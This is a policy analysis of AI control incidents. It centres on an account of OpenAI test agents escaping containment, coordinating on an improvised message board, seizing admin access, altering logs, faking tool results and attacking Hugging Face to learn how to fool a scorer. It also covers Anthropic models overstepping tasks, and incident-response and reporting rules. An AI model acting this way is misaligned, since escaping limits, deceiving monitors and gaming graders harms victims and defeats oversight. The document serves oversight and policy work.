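| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | House discussion draft, not law |
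| EU AI Act | No | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Hashim and colleagues observe that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR proposal would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act goes further because its tests apply before a company uses a model internally. A rule requiring approval only at public release would not have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions and let CAISI require them to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Its emergency halting power would take effect almost immediately, long before most of its other measures.

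Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), defined a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the revised bill ties its blocking power to a similar definition, officials would have struggled to use it against Fable 5 over a few simple flaws. The July version also allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), so a developer could not treat a ban as a one-off expense.

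Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first open a discussion with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission must give reasons for its decision and, unless the matter is urgent, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. In June, Anthropic received neither reasons nor ten working days to respond. The exception for urgent cases is important because the European procedure could otherwise be too slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online.

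Other American drafts take different approaches. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026). A September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan, 2026).

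Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect a developer from another unexplained letter, but evidence of an imminent catastrophe may be hard to obtain before a model is in use.

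None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act has not formally joined the revised one. This Congress ends in early January, when pending bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The power to block a release also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this concern about a proposal that would make CAISI testing mandatory but let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five companies each release a major model every 12 weeks, and CAISI has one team that needs four weeks per model. The team can review three models in 12 weeks, so the other two reach the public untested by CAISI. Under an approval rule like MONITOR's, the same shortage would keep those two models off the market even if they were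 safe.

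## Incident response inside the developer: detection, containment, investigation and recovery

When an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to touch, the developer's own staff have to notice the intrusion, stop it, work out what the agent did and decide when to resume. Reviewing the model before release does little to help them in the first hours. Such events are fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

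The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October, according to 三村 (2026) in *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表 監視・緊急停止・証拠保全など10項目*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The advice applies especially to unreleased models and to models with reduced safeguards, including in safeguards-off testing, according to gHale (2026) in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*.

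### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. Those limits may define the task or keep people in charge, and they can be implicit, so the operator need not have forbidden the exact act. A control incident can occur even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An action counts as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it.

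US law has an older and broader definition of a cybersecurity incident. It covers anything that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as violations of law or security policy. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

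| Example | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email tells an agent to send customer files to a stranger, and the agent does | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| An employee accidentally posts a password online, and nobody has used it yet | Probably, because it puts a system in imminent danger | No, because no agent acted |
| An agent finds that password and uses it to enter a system outside its task | Yes | Yes |
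| An agent told to check invoices also pays one | Not necessarily | Yes, if the payment is significant |
| The bank blocks that payment | Probably not | At least a near miss |

When staff first see an agent sending customer files outside the company, they often can't tell whether a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent read) or the agent's own reasoning caused it. They should stop the agent first and classify the incident later. The classification matters more for the repair, because a prompt injection calls for better handling of untrusted text, while an action nobody instructed may call for changes to the task or the model's training.

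Messages between agents are harder to classify. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents joined in after reading notes from other agents. Treating the agents as a group makes more sense than counting those notes as instructions from an attacker, because the definition covers "one or more" agents and their operator had instructed none of them to break in. If the notes did count as an attacker's instructions, only the agents that started the break-in would have caused a control incident.

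The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies list severity scores as future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. A developer could therefore set the threshold so high that no one senior hears about a failed escape attempt.

### Five stages and ten practices

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages. The table applies them to the developer of Model K, the invented model, after one of its agents tried to reach the internet from a closed test. The last three columns show one workable arrangement.

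| Stage | Practices | What starts it | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | A plan for a new test | Security engineers and the owner of the test | List of what the agent may reach, severity scale, results of drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | The start of the run | On-call staff | The alert, its time, and who decided what about it |
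| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | An alert that staff cannot dismiss | An incident lead with authority to stop the run | Protected logs, a copy of the model version, a list of containment steps |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | The end of the unwanted activity | Someone outside the testing team | A signed restart decision with the test results behind it |
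| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | The first sign that outsiders may be affected | Security, legal and communications staff | Copies of each notice and a public account |

The stages overlap in practice. If Model K's agent did reach an outside system, that system's owner needs a warning while the developer is still collecting evidence, even though reporting comes last in the table.

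The agencies want developers to give an agent only the access its task requires and to run it on infrastructure that they discard afterwards. Agents should communicate only through intended channels, and their network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. Developers should also write down their responses to particular events and build software that can enforce those responses automatically. Their security measures should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. An ordinary company might leave a minor mistake in an internal system for months because few people would look for it, but in a test with a thousand persistent agents, any of them might look for it.

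To prepare staff, the agencies recommend severity criteria, drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Drills can be simple. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

Monitoring may be the weakest stage. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept up with AI's abilities, and that developers cannot contain behavior they cannot see. The fourth practice is to secure the monitors, because a capable agent may find and interfere with them.

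### Why a patch may not be enough

NIST was already collecting complaints about existing response plans before the summer's incidents. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, explained that the administration's AI Action Plan had called for AI to become part of standard incident response. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part in the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, in November.

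Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, warned in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans. Saul argued that every phase of a plan needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. Nelson (2026) says in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's main guide to incident response covers cybersecurity incidents, so it doesn't necessarily help when an agent pays the wrong invoice.

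IR 8621 proposes that NIST update that guide and look into new resources for model developers. NIST would also work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing, and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do. The division of duties is a practical problem because if a hospital's agent deletes patient records, neither the hospital nor the model's developer has enough information to investigate alone.

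In slides for the workshop, Saul (2026) recommended preparing a containment decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. The hospital could use one to decide in advance whether to cut the agent off from patient records while still letting it answer questions.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so their failures may be harder to reproduce than the many software bugs that reappear whenever somebody repeats the same steps. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 200, 100 replays have about a 61% chance of showing nothing wrong, and the developer would need about 600 clean runs to be reasonably confident that a repair had lowered the rate.

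An incident can also have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as prompt injections, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents.

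OpenAI's figures support the first of these causes. In its tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were working on. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. This doesn't prove that impossibility alone led the agents to exceed their limits, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

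Some causes of incidents lie in training. OpenAI found cases in which its training process had rewarded agents for cheating or for exploring parts of their environment they should not have accessed. Such exploration increased during at least one training run for the model behind the attack. Repairing a server does not correct this behavior, which will continue until the developer retrains the model, restricts it or stops using it.

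### OpenAI's response, day by day

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left their test environment during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and also reached other outside systems. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident is separate from how its staff handled it.

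| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it cannot complete tries to reach the internet and fails | – |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team sees forbidden internet access and use of the message board | 18 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
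| 5 July | Responders open a security incident and take a compromised internal service offline | 8 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes | 2 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 1 |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's systems, and continue until 13 July | 3 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 5 |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert; staff begin stopping the tests | 3 |
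| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 36 |

Under the October definitions, OpenAI had a near miss on 8 May and a control incident by 26 May. It opened a security incident 40 days after that, and the alert that exposed the attack on Hugging Face came another 14 days later.

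OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem but moved much faster once it had. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, established OpenAI's role the next day, and disclosed it the day after. Luck played some part in the detection, because the alert was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and had nothing directly to do with Hugging Face.

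On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had drawn less attention, OpenAI might have learned of their role from Hugging Face.

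### The handover that failed

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but perhaps they expected a hacking test to produce hacking.

When the same service failed a week later, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They repaired it, removed a shared password and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI admits that, at the time, the leaders of detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

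The handover failed between the people who had seen the agents cooperating and the people who managed the July response. The responders dealt competently with a compromised server, but they didn't know they also had a group of agents that would look for another way out. Testing resumed two days after the incident opened. An internal team had noticed similar behaviour in May, but OpenAI does not say that this observation reached the July responders.

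OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure will list behaviours that staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part, and specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Severe alerts from monitors that read the models' reasoning now page staff at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

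OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is much easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. More alerts would not have helped on 27 June, when staff received a genuine alert and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake better. If OpenAI had applied it to that alert, the test would have stopped 14 days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

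The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. If a developer gets 20 severe alerts a month, fails to resolve half of them in time, and pauses the affected test for six hours each time, it would lose 60 hours of testing a month. That is a small loss compared with July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But "expected to pause" still leaves some discretion to staff, who may be tired when an alert arrives at night. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

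### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need the agents' logs and may need to rerun the model, so responders can destroy evidence by wiping a server or deleting a dangerous model. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage. After the attack, it moved copies of the research models from their original locations into locked, restricted storage, which protects the evidence and prevents further use.

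Finding every copy took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too. Responders can't stop a model they don't know about, so a developer needs an up-to-date list of which model versions are running and where.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. For Model K, this would mean keeping the exact model version, its instructions, the software around it, every message and tool result, and its written reasoning. All the clocks used to timestamp these records should agree. OpenAI's timeline uses a single time zone, so outsiders can match its entries to other companies' records.

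The developer should store logs where agents cannot write to them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI's agents altered some logs they could reach, though not the ones used to produce the investigators' transcripts. The agents also learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false tool results of this kind.

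A protected log is little help against that trick because it accurately records a false result. The examples were crude tests that investigators spotted easily. In one, a command that should have caused a delay finished at once. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false results unless OpenAI means only that nobody edited the logs afterwards. Investigators can guard against both kinds of deception by comparing transcripts with records from separate systems, such as network traffic.

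### When to restart

OpenAI brought the repaired service back early on 6 July. According to its timeline, there were three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service less than 12 hours later. All three failed, so the repair was working, but something was evidently still trying to connect to the outside. Testing resumed the following day, and agents reached the internet again within about 24 hours.

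The research model had been in training while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. Rebuilding the service removed the old messages, but the model could still have learned to look for such channels. Its agents soon created a new board by another method. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

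The agencies' seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting. Given what happened in July, a developer could reasonably require that:

- staff can explain why the agent acted as it did, or plan on the assumption that it will try again;
- they have removed accounts, files and messages left by earlier agents;
- people and AI systems have attacked the repaired environment and failed to get out;
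- staff have deliberately set off the monitor and the emergency stop, and both worked;
- someone who does not need the test results approves the restart in writing.

OpenAI could not have met the first of these conditions on 7 July because the leaders of the response didn't know that the agents were cooperating. The third condition needs care because the agencies advise using AI systems for such attacks only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

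Since the incident, OpenAI has decided separately for each kind of work whether to let it resume, under conditions covering networks, prompts and monitoring. It kept its internal version of ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

Retraining may not always be necessary. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That may not be enough for a test with many agents. Greenblatt reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven agents, and one successful agent can share its method with the rest.

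### What the outside investigation could establish

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, to investigate how its agents had behaved. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Greenblatt, of Redwood, writes that the investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

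The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Forlini puts the number of messages at 70,000. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the research model for most of the rest.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers. The agents wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

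This difference matters for prevention. A developer could concentrate on hiding the answers better if the agents only wanted the answers, but if they wanted to conceal cheating, the developer also needs to examine what training has taught them about getting caught. The evidence for their motives is good but not conclusive, because it comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of what influenced them.

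OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July and to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That week began on the day testing resumed and ended six days before the alert, so the investigation left out the warnings in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, the decision to restart, and the days when nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack. The agreement also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The public has to rely on OpenAI for information about most of these subjects.

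This is the most serious criticism of the investigation's independence. OpenAI requested it, set its limits and supplied the records. The investigators were independent in a narrower sense, since they published an embarrassing account of the agents' conduct, contradicted the usual explanation of the motive and were open about what they had not examined. But even a completely honest investigator can't report on a decision made outside the agreed dates.

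METR's own standard is more demanding. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to find out which parts mattered. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that basic facts can be published sooner if the first investigation is narrower. The August investigation was of this narrower kind. The eight weeks of access that Anthropic agreed to give METR should allow a deeper one.

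Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether a clear instruction to stay inside the test would have helped. It might have, since a faulty prompt contributed to the UK institute's incident the same month. Future agreements should let investigators publish such material unless it is dangerous. They should also state who chose the transcripts and whether the developer can delay the report or remove passages.

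### What the victims get

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But it is voluntary and written mainly for the organisations that run the agents, so victims cannot use it to demand anything.

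Hugging Face's experience supports the objection. Its investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI had the agents' own transcripts. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own, and Forlini found Hugging Face's account more specific.

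Few victims could do the same. If the agents had entered the network of the hospital with the unpatched mail server, the hospital's two or three technicians might have noticed missing files but never learned where the attack came from. In July, the agents also used an account belonging to a customer of another company and broke into a second customer's application on a cloud service. Such customers may have no security team.

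A victim needs to know quickly which of its systems the agents entered and which data they copied. It may also need evidence for an insurance claim or a lawsuit. The developer holds that evidence and could be the defendant, so its lawyers have reason to release as little as possible.

The agencies could, at little cost, write a companion guide for victims that explains which records to keep and how to ask a developer whether its agents were responsible. NIST can't create a right to compensation, and stopping agents sooner protects future victims better than any advice on cleaning up afterwards, but a guide would still be useful. On 16 July, it would have helped Hugging Face to have a contact at each major AI company who was obliged to check within a day whether the company's agents were responsible. The reporting channel in the federal guidance comes close to this, if developers staff it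 and answer before they are certain they are to blame.

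## Reporting incidents to authorities and to other developers

After a developer has stopped its agents and warned the victims, regulators and other developers may still not know about the incident. Some laws require developers to report incidents to public authorities, and voluntary agreements encourage developers to report them to each other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for such reports, including preventing similar incidents, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

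### The parts of a reporting duty

Suppose an agent built on the invented Model K breaks into a supplier's network during a test. The developer has to work out whether the law counts this as an incident (the trigger), when the reporting period starts and ends, and which authority to tell. It also needs to know what to include in the report, who may read it and what the authority will do next.

| Part | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
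|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | The same four | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Under the Code, when the provider learns that its model was involved |
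| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the same 24-hour rule | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
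| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Under the Code, also the harm, the chain of events, the response and an analysis of causes |
| Readers | Exempt from public records law; officials may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, federal government or state agencies | Exempt from public records law; the office may pass it to other government bodies | Authorities bound by confidentiality rules |
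| Follow-up | The office must review it; yearly anonymised summary from 1 January 2027 | The office must review it; yearly anonymised summary from 1 January 2028 | Corrective measures and, under the Code, further reports until the provider resolves the incident |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words. Illinois uses this definition too, with New York's 72-hour deadline. It covers four kinds of event:

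- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

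The theft of a model's parameters therefore isn't reportable until somebody gets hurt, when an early warning would no longer help that person.

The EU Code's reporting deadlines depend on severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers that sign the Code must also set up ways to track, document and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release.

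### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained how a lawyer could reach that conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, but nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited. The fourth kind, deception, applies only if an event meets all its conditions.

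| Condition | Argument that the break-in met it | Argument that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around their restrictions and faked some tool results | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | It was still a hacking test with the safeguards off |
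| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without instructions | The damage was far below the level of a catastrophe |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, since most improvements in a model's abilities also increase what it could do in an accident. The first looks easier to meet now than it did when they wrote, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood described the faked tool results on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's statement. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report it has filed, but has no procedure for reconsidering an event that the developer never reported.

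Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular. Officials need details to judge whether a model deceived its developer or whether catastrophic risk has risen, but a developer has to provide those details only if one of these has already happened. Even a mandatory report could be very short, leaving out how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and whether staff had seen earlier warning signs.

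New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its shorter deadline would probably not have changed the result because the event fell outside the definition. A broader definition would have mattered much more. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. If that had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired around 29 May, about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have expired around 10 June, still a month before. Regulators could have asked questions while there was still time to prevent the attack, though they might not have understood the report.

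The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair description of the law and a good reason to change it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no deception was involved. Since the break-in, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

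### Why the EU might not hear about the next one

OpenAI notified the EU, but Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post, which suggests that the notice came after the post. The reporting duty already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

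The Commission has interpreted a related duty broadly. Latham & Watkins reports that, under draft guidance on AI systems, an incident is reportable even if the system caused the harm indirectly, for example when its wrong medical analysis misleads a doctor and the patient suffers. But one of the listed harms must still have occurred. The draft guidance also concerns high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for those.

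A company could also try to avoid the reporting duty by relying on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. The company could argue that it never chose to test in the real world. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the exemption exists to protect research and someone else's server is not part of that research. Still, a regulator would have to win that argument before it could rely on the reporting duty.

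Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in. If a future break-in involved only an unreleased model, targeted a company outside the EU and caused no serious harm to property, the developer would have two separate arguments for not reporting it.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

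The EU does have a useful power to ask for more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents both companies had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient. The requests covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. SB 53's reporting section gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

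### How long Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several actions its models had taken during testing without being told to. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

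In another case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and contacted the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Most of that delay came before a reporting deadline would normally start. If the model sent the tip on 20 July, Anthropic found it on 25 September and the police heard on 5 October, detection took 67 days and notification another 10. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have saved seven of those 77 days. Better monitoring could have saved weeks, along with any time detectives spent investigating a murder that never happened. In the visa case, noticing the May applications promptly could have prevented the August ones.

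A law can set a strict reporting deadline and still give developers a reason to monitor less carefully, because a company that doesn't detect an incident has nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to monitor agents that can reach outside systems, and to state in every report when the event happened, when staff detected it and when they notified others. A regulator could then see whether a company was slow to detect the incident or to report it.

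Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering its breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. New York's reporting deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which suits this problem better than California's, which runs from "discovering" the incident. But neither state's deadline would have applied here, because the breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident. The visa applications and the police tip probably weren't either.

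### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report their models' incidents immediately and to repair any harm without delay. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which includes channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

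Without a defined trigger or starting point, it is hard to say when a company has broken a rule to report "immediately", even though this sounds stricter than 72 hours. The task force covers a wide range of events, including jailbreaks, while the guidance covers agents that break their operators' limits without being told to. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Developers may comply anyway because they saw the government suspend access to Fable 5 in June.

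The choice of recipient could affect how much developers disclose. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and one of its senior officials is now designing the process by which Anthropic would report its incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal from researchers in universities, institutes and industry, treats independence as essential in any government recipient. It also calls for secure handling of information, technical competence and the authority to act. The NSA should do well on secure handling and technical competence, but a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, may doubt the agency's independence.

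### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September, before the federal guidance appeared, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
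5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

There is a strong case for reporting near misses. OpenAI had one on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, 64 days before other agents began to compromise Hugging Face. That attempt alone would probably not have alarmed anybody, but if several developers had reported agents escaping or trying to escape after getting impossible tasks, a regulator could have noticed the pattern before any single company did. However, agents run into blocked connections so often that the volume of reports would be a problem.

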